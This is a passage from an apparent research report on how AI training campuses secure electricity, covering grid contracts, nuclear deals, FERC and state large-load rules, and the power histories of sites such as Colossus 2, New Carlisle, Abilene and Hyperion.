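Larger tests are only beginning. SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026) reports that a California data center using the company's software "flexed its entire load" during peak demand, but does not give its size. The next big test will be at a 96 MW facility in Manassas, Virginia. Latitude Media's *How the world's first flexible AI factory will work in tandem* reported that the facility would open in the first half of 2026, but by August the opening had slipped to later in the year.

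Cryptocurrency mines are the closest precedent in size. Norris and colleagues note that more than 750 MW of mining load had registered with ERCOT as controllable, and that one mining company at times cut its load by 95%. This shows that grid operators can work with computing loads of hundreds of megawatts. But mining computers work independently, and a company that turns them off loses only the income from those hours, so mines provide little evidence of how a training run would cope with such cuts.

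### OpenAI's plan for Georgia

The largest commitment so far is in Effingham County, near Savannah. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) says the company is contracting for 3.2 GW, which Georgia Power will deliver in phases between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI promises to reduce the campus's consumption before a shortage affects residential customers. Georgia Power (2026) says the 25-year agreement allows for reductions of up to 1,000 MW, which will let it invest in fewer new power plants. State regulators have since approved the contract, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*.

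The campus can give up at most 31% of its load, so Georgia Power still has to plan for the other 2.2 GW even in the worst hour. If the power were added in equal yearly phases, about 1.9 GW would be available by the end of 2030, but neither company has published a schedule. Their announcements also omit how many hours a year the utility may cut the campus's power, how long a cut may last and how much notice the utility must give, so outsiders can't calculate how much the agreement would disrupt a training run. NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power* quotes a Sierra Club organizer who accused the utility of redacting entire contracts.

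A 1 GW cut would be about 19,000 times as large as the deepest cut in London, which was roughly 52 kW. The software that limits each chip's power should work on a large campus much as it does on a small cluster, because every server carries out its own instructions. The small tests are weaker evidence about cooling systems and whole buildings. They also did not include a single job spread across most of a campus, and they could not show how the grid reacts when a gigawatt of demand disappears within a minute. If OpenAI fills the Georgia site with a mix of training and user traffic, the London results are a reasonable guide to which jobs would absorb the cut. If it uses the site for one very large run, that run will have to slow down or pause unless OpenAI installs enough batteries or generators to replace the gigawatt.

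## Contracts, tariffs and rulings: what one buyer can secure

AI companies sign several kinds of long-term electricity contract, including OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power. Some supply a campus with power at every hour, while others only fix a price. Announcements describe nearly all of them in megawatts, which makes them look interchangeable. Few will bring a new plant into service before 2030.

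### What a long-term contract delivers

Many power purchase agreements are purely financial. Suppose a campus developer and the owner of a solar farm agree on a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The owner sells the farm's output into the regional market. When the market price is $30, the developer pays the owner $20 per megawatt-hour, and when it is $80, the owner pays the developer $30. The farm may be several states away, and the campus still buys its electricity from a local utility or retailer. The steady income helps the owner borrow money to build the farm, so the contract may add a new plant to the grid. But it doesn't give the campus a grid connection, or any priority when the region runs short of power.

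A contract for 1 GW of solar provides far less than a 1 GW campus needs, because at the national capacity factor of 22% the farm produces an average of 220 MW, and nothing at night. The developer can match the campus's annual energy use by contracting for 4.5 GW of solar. Those farms may produce more than 4 GW at noon, most of which goes to other customers, but other plants still have to supply the whole 1 GW at midnight. PJM would count the 4.5 GW as only about 320 MW of accredited capacity, so someone has to provide the remaining 680 MW.

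The Los Angeles Times' *Meta signs multi-gigawatt nuclear deals to power AI data centers* (2026) describes Microsoft's 2024 agreement with Brookfield, for more than 10.5 GW of renewable capacity, as the biggest corporate clean-energy purchase ever announced. At US capacity factors, 10.5 GW would produce an average of 2.3 GW if it were all solar and 3.6 GW if it were all wind.

Physical supply from a neighboring plant is closer to what a training campus needs. The plant can feed the campus directly, or feed the grid while the campus draws from a nearby substation. A nuclear plant runs day and night, but each reactor stops for several weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel and sometimes breaks down. The campus therefore needs backup from the grid or its own generators, unless it can shut down too.

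State law generally obliges a utility to supply customers in its territory who accept its approved terms, and the utility has to find the capacity. This duty to serve is the best protection a campus can get against a shortage in any particular hour, but it doesn't guarantee an early connection date.

The duty can also add customers to a region that is already short of supply. PJM's market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may refuse service to large loads it cannot serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026 because the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any rule without that authority, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). Existing customers therefore share the reliability risk when a new campus connects.

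### Are existing plants already committed?

In 2024 Epoch AI inferred that large plants had already committed much of their output under long-term contracts. Later deals suggest that this was too pessimistic for merchant plants, which sell into competitive markets. Talen Energy sold Amazon about three-quarters of the output of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In October 2026, Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, agreed to supply Google with 2,700 MW from its existing fleet. Zerohedge's *Google Plugs Into Constellation’s Nuclear Reactors* (2026), a post on a financial blog, says that for most of the year investors had worried that nobody was signing data-center contracts in PJM. Their worry suggests that the plants still had output to sell.

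Plants owned by regulated utilities are harder to buy from because their output already serves the utility's customers. Buying from any existing plant only takes power away from other users, so Amazon's contract with Susquehanna does not reduce PJM's capacity shortfall.

The table lists the main nuclear deals. Most of the terms of the autumn 2026 deals come from World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *CEG, VST, TLN Jump*, and most of the others come from the companies' announcements. "Upgrades" are improvements that raise the output of existing reactors.

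| Buyer, seller and plant | MW | Start | Length | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Talen, Susquehanna | 1,920 | rising until 2032 | to 2042 | existing |
| Microsoft–Constellation, Crane (once Three Mile Island 1) | 835 | planned for 2027 | 20 years | restarted |
| Meta–Constellation, Clinton | 1,121 | 2027 | 20 years | existing |
| Meta–Vistra, three plants | 2,609 | 2026 to 2034 | 20 years | 2,176 existing, 433 upgrades |
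| Meta–Oklo and TerraPower | up to about 4,000 | 2030 to 2035 | not stated | new reactors |
| Google–NextEra, Duane Arnold | 615 | planned for 2029 | 25 years | restarted |
| Google–Georgia Power, Vogtle and Hatch | 96 | not stated | not stated | upgrades |
| Amazon–Constellation, Calvert Cliffs | 690 | not stated | 20 years | about 500 existing, 190 upgrades |
| Google–Constellation, 11 reactors | 890 | 2028 to 2032 | 20 years | upgrades |
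| Google–Constellation, general supply | 2,700 | not stated | 15 years | existing |

Oracle has also agreed to take some of the output of Point Beach in Wisconsin, subject to state approval, but has not said how much.

Amazon's purchases from Susquehanna might reach 1,200 MW by 2029, though the only source for that figure is AllMind AI, an automated news service. The estimate below of how much power could reach the buyers by the end of 2030 assumes that both restarts succeed, that Constellation finishes half of Google's upgrades and all of Georgia Power's are done, and that no other upgrades or new reactors are ready. It also assumes that the 2,700 MW supply contract has begun.

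$$7.7\ \text{(existing)} + 1.45\ \text{(restarted)} + 0.54\ \text{(upgrades)} \approx 9.7\ \text{GW}$$

About four-fifths of the total is therefore diverted from other users, and only about 2 GW adds to national supply. If Susquehanna reached its full volume and Constellation finished all its upgrades for Google and Amazon by 2030, the total would be about 11 GW, with 2.6 GW of it new supply. The central estimate falls to 7 GW without Google's general supply contract, which is not linked to any particular plant and may not provide nuclear power, since Constellation also runs gas plants.

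These totals cover several companies and many sites. Susquehanna is the largest block from a single plant, and even its full 1.9 GW would be too little for a 3 GW campus. The companies will also use much of the power for work other than training.

The deals are good evidence of which company has agreed to pay, for how long, and what the seller has promised to deliver by a given date. They are weaker evidence that the work will finish on time, since developers in PJM have abandoned many projects even after signing connection agreements. Upgrades to working reactors are probably less risky than new reactors, because the plant and its grid connection already exist, and restarts fall somewhere in between. A contract may compensate the buyer if a plant is late, but the campus would still need another source of power.

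### The Susquehanna dispute

In 2024 Talen sold Amazon a data-center campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant and agreed to supply it with up to 960 MW. The campus already had a direct connection to the plant, but the existing grid agreement limited that connection to 300 MW. Talen, PJM and the local utility, PPL, asked FERC to approve an amendment raising the limit.

Two other utilities, AEP and Exelon, objected. PJM customers share the cost of the transmission network based on how much power they draw from it at peak times. A campus connected on the plant's side of the meter takes electricity before it reaches the network, so the campus can appear to use no grid power and avoid these charges. The utilities argued that the campus would still benefit from the grid, which keeps the plant's frequency and voltage steady. Talen maintained that the campus would not draw power from the grid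 and so should not pay for it.

Both arguments have some force. A campus that shuts down whenever its reactor stops requires fewer power lines than an ordinary customer. But Amazon is unlikely to want hundreds of megawatts of computers sitting idle during every refueling, and a campus that relies on the grid for backup should help pay for it. The direct connection would also remove 960 MW of reliable supply from the regional market, regardless of the grid charges.

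FERC rejected the amendment in November 2024, finding that the applicants hadn't justified departing from PJM's standard terms. In June 2025, Talen and Amazon announced a larger contract, under which Talen says it will supply 1,920 MW through 2042 to the campus and other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania. Converge Digest reports that under the new arrangement, Susquehanna feeds the grid, Talen is the retail supplier and PPL delivers the power. Utility Dive reported that the original 300 MW would move to the same arrangement in spring 2026, after transmission upgrades, and that the change did not need FERC's approval.

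After losing the case, Amazon contracted for twice as much power in exchange for becoming an ordinary grid customer. The American Public Power Association reports that deliveries should reach the full volume no later than 2032, although the companies may speed this up.

### Co-location rules for PJM

The Susquehanna ruling settled one application but left other developers unsure what FERC would accept. In February 2025, FERC opened a wider case on co-location, in which a large customer connects on a power plant's side of the meter. That December, it found PJM's co-location rules unjust and unreasonable. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that the old rules for on-site generation suited small installations such as rooftop solar, but that a large data center could draw heavily on the grid if its plant failed.

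FERC ordered PJM to offer three new kinds of transmission service alongside its ordinary firm service:

| Service | What the campus can draw from the grid |
|---|---|
| Interim non-firm | power when the network can carry it, until the upgrades needed for firm service are ready |
| Firm contract demand | up to a fixed number of megawatts, with firm service |
| Non-firm contract demand | power only when the network has room and there is no emergency |

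Suppose a 1 GW campus sits next to its own 1 GW gas plant and buys 300 MW of firm contract demand. If the plant breaks down, the campus must quickly cut its use to 300 MW or switch to other on-site power, and protective equipment enforces the limit. PJM plans for 300 MW instead of 1 GW. At the 2028/29 capacity price, the campus would pay about $33 million a year for capacity, compared with $112 million for the full gigawatt. With non-firm contract demand, it would pay no capacity charge because PJM would not plan for any of its load.

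The plant benefits too. If a 1,000 MW plant uses 900 MW on site, PJM needs to study only the effect of sending the other 100 MW to the grid, as Mondaq explains. This could avoid upgrades that the full output would require. In April 2026, FERC accepted rules that let some plants operate provisionally before all their grid upgrades are complete, according to National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection*.

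FERC largely upheld its decision in June 2026. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports that FERC also ruled that customers with their own generation behind the meter may use the new services if they can limit what they take from the grid. But these services were not available at the end of November. PJM has asked for them to take effect on March 16, 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

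For a developer willing to build its own plant, the order is probably more useful than any of the contracts for existing nuclear power, because it makes new generation easier to combine with a modest amount of grid backup. The developer still has to obtain turbines, fuel and permits.

### The federal rulemaking on large loads

The Department of Energy's October 2025 proposal would have standardized procedures and agreements for connecting large loads nationwide. FERC agreed in April 2026 that reform was urgent, but its June orders left each grid operator to propose its own rules. The law firm Willkie (2026) contrasts this with FERC's earlier reform of power-plant connections, which required utilities to adopt standard language and led to litigation. Separate orders may be quicker to settle but leave developers with different rules in different regions.

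In its order to PJM, FERC asked for clearer studies, service for flexible loads and a standard cost-recovery agreement. Under the agreement, a customer would pay for the network upgrades it needs even if its project fails. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) also covers plants built near a campus that don't share its meter, for instance those no more than two substations away. PJM could study such a plant together with the campus, since much of the power would travel only a short distance.

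FERC said the new rules should not disrupt existing commercial arrangements, which favors developers who signed early. Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order did not settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

PJM answered in November with its proposal for a joint one-year study of loads and plants. Even if FERC approves it, PJM would probably not accept the first applications until late November 2027. A twelve-month study would then finish near the end of 2028, leaving two years to build before the end of 2030. Transformers can take longer than that to arrive, so a campus that waits for the new process would need either a site that requires few grid upgrades or a developer willing to order equipment before the study is finished. Other grid operators have also filed proposals, and the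 large-load rules remain unfinished in most regions.

### Large-load tariffs

While FERC works on transmission service, states are changing what large customers owe their local utilities. A large-load tariff protects other customers from paying for what the utility builds to meet a campus's request for a gigawatt if the campus then uses much less or never opens.

AEP Ohio's tariff, which state regulators approved in July 2025, applies to new data centers larger than 25 MW. Its main terms deal with different ways in which a project can fail:

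- A minimum payment covers the campus that opens but uses less than it requested. AEP Ohio charges for at least 85% of the contracted capacity.
- The contract length stops a customer from leaving after a few years. AEP Ohio's lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years in which demand ramps up.
- Collateral covers a developer that goes bankrupt. AEP Ohio requires data centers to prove that they can meet their obligations, and a weaker company may have to post security.
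- An exit fee recovers part of the cost when a customer cancels.

Virginia regulators approved similar terms for Dominion in November 2025, to take effect in January 2027. New customers of 25 MW or more must commit for 14 years and pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and at least 60% of their contracted generation. AEP Ohio has no equivalent generation charge because its customers choose their own electricity suppliers, while Dominion owns power plants and could be left paying for a plant it no longer needs.

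To see what a 1 GW campus would commit under AEP Ohio's terms, assume that delivery costs $8 per kilowatt a month. The actual price will differ. Assume also that the contracted capacity averages 500 MW over a four-year ramp, then stays at 1 GW for eight years. The minimum payments total

$$0.85 \times \$8 \times 12 \times \left[(4 \times 500{,}000) + (8 \times 1{,}000{,}000)\right] \approx \$816\ \text{million}.$$

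After the ramp, the minimum payment is about $82 million a year. An exit fee equal to three years of minimum payments would be $245 million. If the utility required collateral for half the total commitment, the developer would have to post $408 million.

Under Dominion's terms, the same campus would pay for at least 850 MW of wires and 600 MW of generation. If generation cost another $15 per kilowatt a month and the ramp were the same, the minimum payment over 14 years would be about $2.3 billion. That is still only 13% of the roughly $17.5 billion cost of chips for a 1 GW campus under the report's earlier assumptions.

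A serious AI company can therefore afford these terms, but someone who wants to reserve land and sell it later probably can't. This helps explain why AEP Ohio's queue shrank so much after it introduced its tariff. The terms are less effective against risks that last longer than the contract. A gas plant can operate for 30 years or more, so if the campus leaves after year 14, other customers may have to pay the rest of the plant's cost. A minimum payment by the customer also doesn't ensure that the utility will finish the substation on time.

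### Connecting without firm service

PJM tried to connect large loads before there was enough generation to serve them. Its proposed interim service covered new loads of 50 MW or more that had not secured their own supply by June 2027. During a shortage, these loads would have to cut their use before PJM called on customers it already pays to reduce demand. *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* (Tom's Hardware) reports that PJM would have paid these loads half the penalty rate for existing demand-reduction customers in a full emergency.

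PJM could not have cut off individual campuses itself and would have relied on utilities and states to do so, which was part of the legal difficulty. When FERC rejected most of the scheme on October 9, it also objected that the rules might discriminate between customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reports that only two small pieces survived.

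Google had announced its Constellation deals three days earlier. Krishnan (2026), in *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid*, writes that they were partly a response to PJM's plan for data centers to bring their own power. The plan seems to have influenced a large contract even though most of the plan never took effect. Only the 890 MW of upgrades in that contract would add capacity. Developers have less reason to make similar deals unless PJM or the states revive the requirement.

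The transmission services PJM filed in November offer another route to a non-firm connection. They limit what a campus can draw from the network, so they do not fully replace the rejected interim service, which dealt with a regional shortage of power plants. The Southwest Power Pool has its own conditional service for large loads, which FERC cited approvingly in June.

Texas has fewer jurisdictional problems because the state regulates both retail service and most of ERCOT's operations. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, generally covers new loads of 75 MW or more. Applicants must disclose whether they are seeking power for the same project elsewhere in Texas, show that they control the site, and pay at least $100,000 for the initial study. They must also provide financial security before the utility commits to serve them.

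The law makes grid service less firm for large customers in an emergency. Those that connect after 2025 need equipment that allows the utility to disconnect them when ERCOT orders cuts to prevent a wider blackout. A campus may therefore lose grid power during extreme cold, even after years of full service. ERCOT can also direct some customers to use their backup generators. The law separately creates a voluntary program that pays large customers to reduce demand when given advance notice.

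Senate Bill 6 also makes it harder to divert power from an existing Texas plant. A new large load needs state approval to share an existing plant's grid connection, and regulators can impose conditions to protect reliability. A campus with a new plant avoids much of this difficulty.

Unlike AEP Ohio's tariff, the Texas law has not yet shrunk the queue of large loads. ERCOT's queue kept growing after the law passed, although regulators were still implementing some of its rules. A $100,000 study fee is only ten cents per kilowatt for a 1 GW project, so any deterrent effect will have to come mainly from the disclosure and security requirements.

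## How the largest campuses built so far got their power

Several companies now run campuses of around a gigawatt, and how they got their power is more direct evidence than any forecast or contract. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, SpaceX's campus in Memphis, as the world's largest, with 1,246 MW of IT power. It started on its own gas turbines. Amazon's campus for the AI company Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, came second with 1,037 MW and runs on the grid. Both campuses are far short of 5 GW. The figures are outside estimates, because companies seldom publish how much power a site can draw.

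### Measuring a campus from outside

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat, so a data center can run only as many chips as it can cool. Most of the cooling equipment at large AI data centers stands beside the buildings or on their roofs, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts count the cooling units and their fans, then estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products:

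$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{number of cooling units} \times \text{capacity of each}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

To get facility power, the analysts multiply IT power by 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better information about a site. This overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

At one Google building in Omaha, for example, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model's estimate of their capacity was 210.5 MW, close to the 212 MW calculated from the water flow stated in a permit. The method can also produce large errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a building on Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, it gave 1.5 GW, which was implausible for the building's size.

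Permits and company statements help check estimates of a data center's power based on its cooling. A data center usually needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators or gas turbines, and the application often lists their number and size. If a company discloses how many chips a site has, multiplying that number by the power per chip gives a better estimate than one based on cooling. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

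Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that range is about 890 to 1,740 MW, so the ranking of the top two campuses could easily be wrong. Epoch AI also expects its dates to be within six months of the actual dates 80% of the time.

The size of a campus depends on whether one counts the power that its developer has announced, built, energized or used. In April 2026, the plan for Abilene was 1.2 GW of facility power. Epoch AI at first counted four of the eight buildings as operating, or 0.6 GW. It cut its estimate to two buildings and about 0.3 GW, according to its *Changelog*, after a post by Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied that only 200 MW of IT power was running. AI data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, so the campus was probably drawing about 0.2 GW, a sixth of the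 planned power.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centers larger than 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned capacity. It concludes that a quarter of the planned power will be in use. Its assumptions imply a somewhat higher share, because completed sites that fall short of their planned capacity still use some power.

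### The record since 2024

The record for IT power at one site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The table lists the six records behind that trend and the sites that Epoch AI, as of September 2026, expected to set the next ones.

| Date | Campus | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion (Nebraska) | 237 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (Memphis) | 278 |
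| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |
| *Expected October 2026* | New Carlisle | 1,037 |
| *Expected February 2027* | Colossus 2 | 1,531 |
| *Expected January 2028* | Meta Hyperion (Louisiana) | 1,676 |
| *Expected March 2028* | New Carlisle | 1,925 |
| *Expected May 2028* | Microsoft Fairwater (Wisconsin) | 2,263 |

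New Carlisle reached 1,037 MW by early November. The record for power capacity has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling about every seven months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more work per watt.

The three sites due in 2028 have only about half the power that the trend predicts. In a line fitted to all eleven points, growth slows after June 2026 to a doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI rightly calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, because five of the points are building plans. If the record keeps doubling every 20 months from Fairwater's 2,263 MW, it will pass 6 GW before the end of 2030, but it will stay at 2.3 GW if no developer builds anything larger. Neither outcome can be ruled out from this series, since few of the campuses that could set a record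 in 2030 are far enough along to photograph.

Fairwater's 2,263 MW would correspond to about 2.7 GW of facility power at an overhead factor of 1.2, or 3.2 GW at 1.4. The higher figure may be closer because air cooling is less efficient than evaporative cooling. With either factor, no campus on Epoch AI's list reaches 5 GW by mid-2028.

### How long a gigawatt takes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years, though some of the sites were still unfinished. Its page on one of the Texas sites, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing. At that pace, a campus that breaks ground in mid-2028 would reach its first gigawatt around the end of 2030.

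These figures count time only from the start of site work, however. If a developer spends three years negotiating a grid connection before clearing any land, then two years building a gigawatt of capacity, the figures include only the two years. The median therefore measures how fast companies build once they expect to have power, and leaves out much of the wait described in the section on connection queues.

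In November 2025, Epoch AI also forecast when five campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power. We can check those dates against its later estimates.

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | between April and June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | about 0.8 to 0.9 GW in late November |
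| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | about 0.8 to 0.95 GW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | by early November 2026 |

All five sites were late, most by a few months. Delays that short are within the error of the dates, but random error alone would probably have made one or two sites early. Part of the gap for Prometheus arose because Epoch AI stopped counting five ordinary data centers and a tent building in its total in April 2026. Slips of this size matter little for a deadline four years away, but they matter more to a developer who plans to start a training run on a particular date.

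### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is the clearest example of a campus that was built first and joined the grid afterward. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, built the data center on Tulane Road in Memphis and put gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI dates the first 239 MW of IT power to October 2025, though the trade press usually gives January 2026 as the start of operation. The site had 490 MW by April and 946 MW by June.

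The grid supplied little of the power for SpaceX's two Memphis campuses. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the local utility provided less than 160 MW to the two combined, and the company supplied the rest from its own microgrids.

Skidmore, a reporter for DataCenter Dynamics, describes how the turbines brought the company into conflict with environmental and civil rights groups. In February 2026, a coalition including the NAACP announced that it intended to sue over 27 turbines that it said had no permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator then issued an air permit for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW. Opponents appealed the permit and filed a federal lawsuit alleging that the company had violated the Clean Air Act. In July, the company was reported to have agreed to remove 69 turbines over the following year and replace them with a permanent 1.2 GW plant. Mississippi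 upheld the permit for the 41 turbines in November, and these will probably make up the permanent plant.

None of this seems to have slowed the campus's growth much, since its estimated capacity nearly doubled between April and June, during the dispute. Another developer may not be able to do the same, because a court could treat unpermitted turbines more strictly and neighbors now know to look for them.

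Meanwhile, the company was arranging a grid connection with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region. On August 20, TVA's board approved a SpaceX affiliate's request for more than 100 MW, and the affiliate became a direct TVA customer. SpaceX agreed to build the transmission lines and transformers. On November 29, Musk wrote that the campus was being connected at 500 kilovolts and that the link "will provide almost a gigawatt of additional power". TVA confirmed within about two days that Colossus 2 was connected to its grid, but did not confirm the gigawatt figure or say how much power the campus could draw immediately.

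Musk's figure is a plausible size for the link. The current 1,246 MW of IT load needs about 1.5 to 1.7 GW of facility power at an overhead factor of 1.2 to 1.4, which is more than the permanent plant can produce. Two more buildings are due to open, and another gigawatt would cover them. But TVA's August approval sets only a minimum of 100 MW, and neither party has said publicly whether the service is firm.

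The connection came just over three months after the board's approval, so SpaceX had presumably ordered its transformers well in advance. The grid power arrived 10 to 13 months after the campus began operating, and the turbines made up the shortfall until then.

*Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that SpaceX plans 3.3 GWh of battery storage at the campus and must remove the last temporary turbines by July 2027. The batteries will help with short interruptions, but at 1.7 GW they would last about two hours, far less than the 16-hour shortages that Brancucci and colleagues simulated.

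### New Carlisle and Abilene

The New Carlisle and Abilene campuses both started in 2024 but took opposite approaches to power. Amazon connected its New Carlisle, Indiana, campus to the grid. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that Amazon finished the first 500 MW in June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026.

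At Abilene, the developer Crusoe builds the data centers, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe applied in August 2024 to build a 360 MW gas plant on the site and received a permit six days later. It ordered 29 turbines derived from jet engines because the wait for the larger turbines that utilities prefer had grown to as much as seven years. The campus also takes power from the grid, including local wind power.

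The first two buildings opened in September 2025, a year after Crusoe began building them, which was faster than anything else Cleanview had measured. During the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment took the campus offline for days at a time, The Information reported. Crusoe had planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026. Cleanview reported that they were still not online in June, but Epoch AI dates them to late May. By early November, Epoch AI counted 824 MW of IT power across all eight buildings, or roughly 1.2 GW of facility power.

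Cleanview concludes that grid power, not jet engines, delivered the first gigawatt campus. This is true of New Carlisle and Abilene, but Colossus 2, which used on-site turbines, complicates the comparison. In late 2025, xAI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW in February 2026 after 12 months, which implies that construction began around February 2025. The campus reached 1 GW by June 2026, after about 16 months. New Carlisle took 18 to 24 months, depending on the start date used. On-site turbines therefore seem to have saved Colossus 2 a few months of construction, and perhaps a long wait for a grid connection before construction, while Abilene benefited less from them. Three campuses are too few to say which approach is usually faster.

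### Stargate's plans and what has opened

OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion program of data centers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found in April 2026 that 0.3 GW was operating, all of it at Abilene, of more than 9 GW projected by 2029. A week later, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW by 2029. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI was counting signed contracts, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) made clear.

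Abilene's growth since then brings the operating total to about 1.2 GW of facility power, roughly an eighth of the planned total. The other six sites had no operating capacity in April.

| Stargate site | Planned facility power (GW) | Construction began | Planned source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Q2 2024 | on-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Q3 2025 | on-site gas |
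| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Q4 2025 | on-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Q3 2025 | mostly on-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Q1 2026 | grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Q4 2025 | grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Q4 2025 | grid |

Stargate's planned sites include 5.4 GW that will rely mainly on their own power plants and about 3 GW on the grid. Stargate will therefore mainly be a test of how fast companies can build their own plants.

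Epoch AI projects that five of these sites will be complete in the last quarter of 2028. It bases the Milam date on earlier campuses, which took a median of 2 to 2.5 years to reach 1 GW. The date therefore assumes that Milam will progress about as fast as the campuses that succeeded, and isn't based on any turbine delivery or utility schedule. The two largest sites would have to add capacity faster than the median campus, because they need 2 GW or more in about three years.

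The New Mexico campus looks the least certain. OpenAI's partners plan to power the site, known as Project Jupiter, with 2.45 GW of natural gas fuel cells, which have mostly served sites of a few megawatts. In March 2026, the state's land office blocked a pipeline that would have carried gas to the campus. Environmental groups were also asking FERC for a slower permitting process, which Cleanview thinks could delay the project by years. Construction is going ahead without a settled route for the gas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a satellite image from June that shows structural work on the main buildings and two cleared areas that are probably for power generation.

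A smaller project in New Jersey, which the cloud company Nebius is building for Microsoft, has a similar problem. Its developer secured 400 MW of engines from a manufacturer that usually supplies cruise ships, but by June it had repeatedly failed to get an air permit for them.

The delays that sources attribute to power all involve on-site generation: failed equipment at Abilene, a blocked pipeline in New Mexico and a missing permit in New Jersey. Grid connections aren't necessarily more dependable. When a utility can't serve a campus, the developer usually finds out before starting to build, so the delay occurs in the connection queue rather than during construction.

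### Fairwater, Prometheus and Hyperion

Microsoft has several campuses named Fairwater. The one near Atlanta had 321 MW of IT power in October 2025 and 636 MW by June 2026. The Wisconsin campus opened with 369 MW in April 2026. Epoch AI expected that figure to double by February 2027 and to reach 2,263 MW in May 2028, which would make the campus the largest data center in the world. In November 2025, Epoch AI had forecast that the campus would be finished by September 2027, so the expected completion date has moved back eight months in less than a year.

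Meta's Prometheus, in and around New Albany, Ohio, grew from 76 MW in October 2025 to 676 MW in late November 2026. In September, Epoch AI had expected 785 MW by the end of October. Like other entries in the series, Prometheus is a group of buildings, which under Epoch AI's definition can be up to about 10 km apart and don't have to be networked together. The total is therefore an upper limit on the power Meta could use there for one training run.

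Epoch AI's series doesn't separate grid power from on-site power, so the growth of Fairwater and Prometheus is little evidence of spare capacity on the grid.

Hyperion, Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, uses a third arrangement, in which the utility builds new power plants for one customer. In August 2025, Louisiana's Public Service Commission approved the utility Entergy's plan to build three combined-cycle gas plants with a total capacity of about 2.3 GW. Entergy then expected to finish two of them in late 2028 and the third in 2029. Epoch AI expects the campus to have about 2 GW of facility power at the start of 2028, including about 1.7 GW for IT equipment. If Entergy keeps to its schedule, it will have to serve Hyperion from its existing plants for most of 2028, or Meta will have to fill the buildings more slowly than Epoch AI expects.

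Hyperion is a grid campus because a utility, Entergy, delivers its power and plans for its peak demand. The region doesn't need spare capacity, though, because Entergy is building new plants to serve the campus. This is probably the most relevant model for a multi-gigawatt campus by 2030, at least where one company owns both the plants and the wires and regulators approve quickly. But there is little time left to copy it. Entergy's first plants take more than three years from approval, so a utility on the same schedule that wins approval in mid-2027 would finish its first plants around the end of 2030.

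### Which campuses get counted

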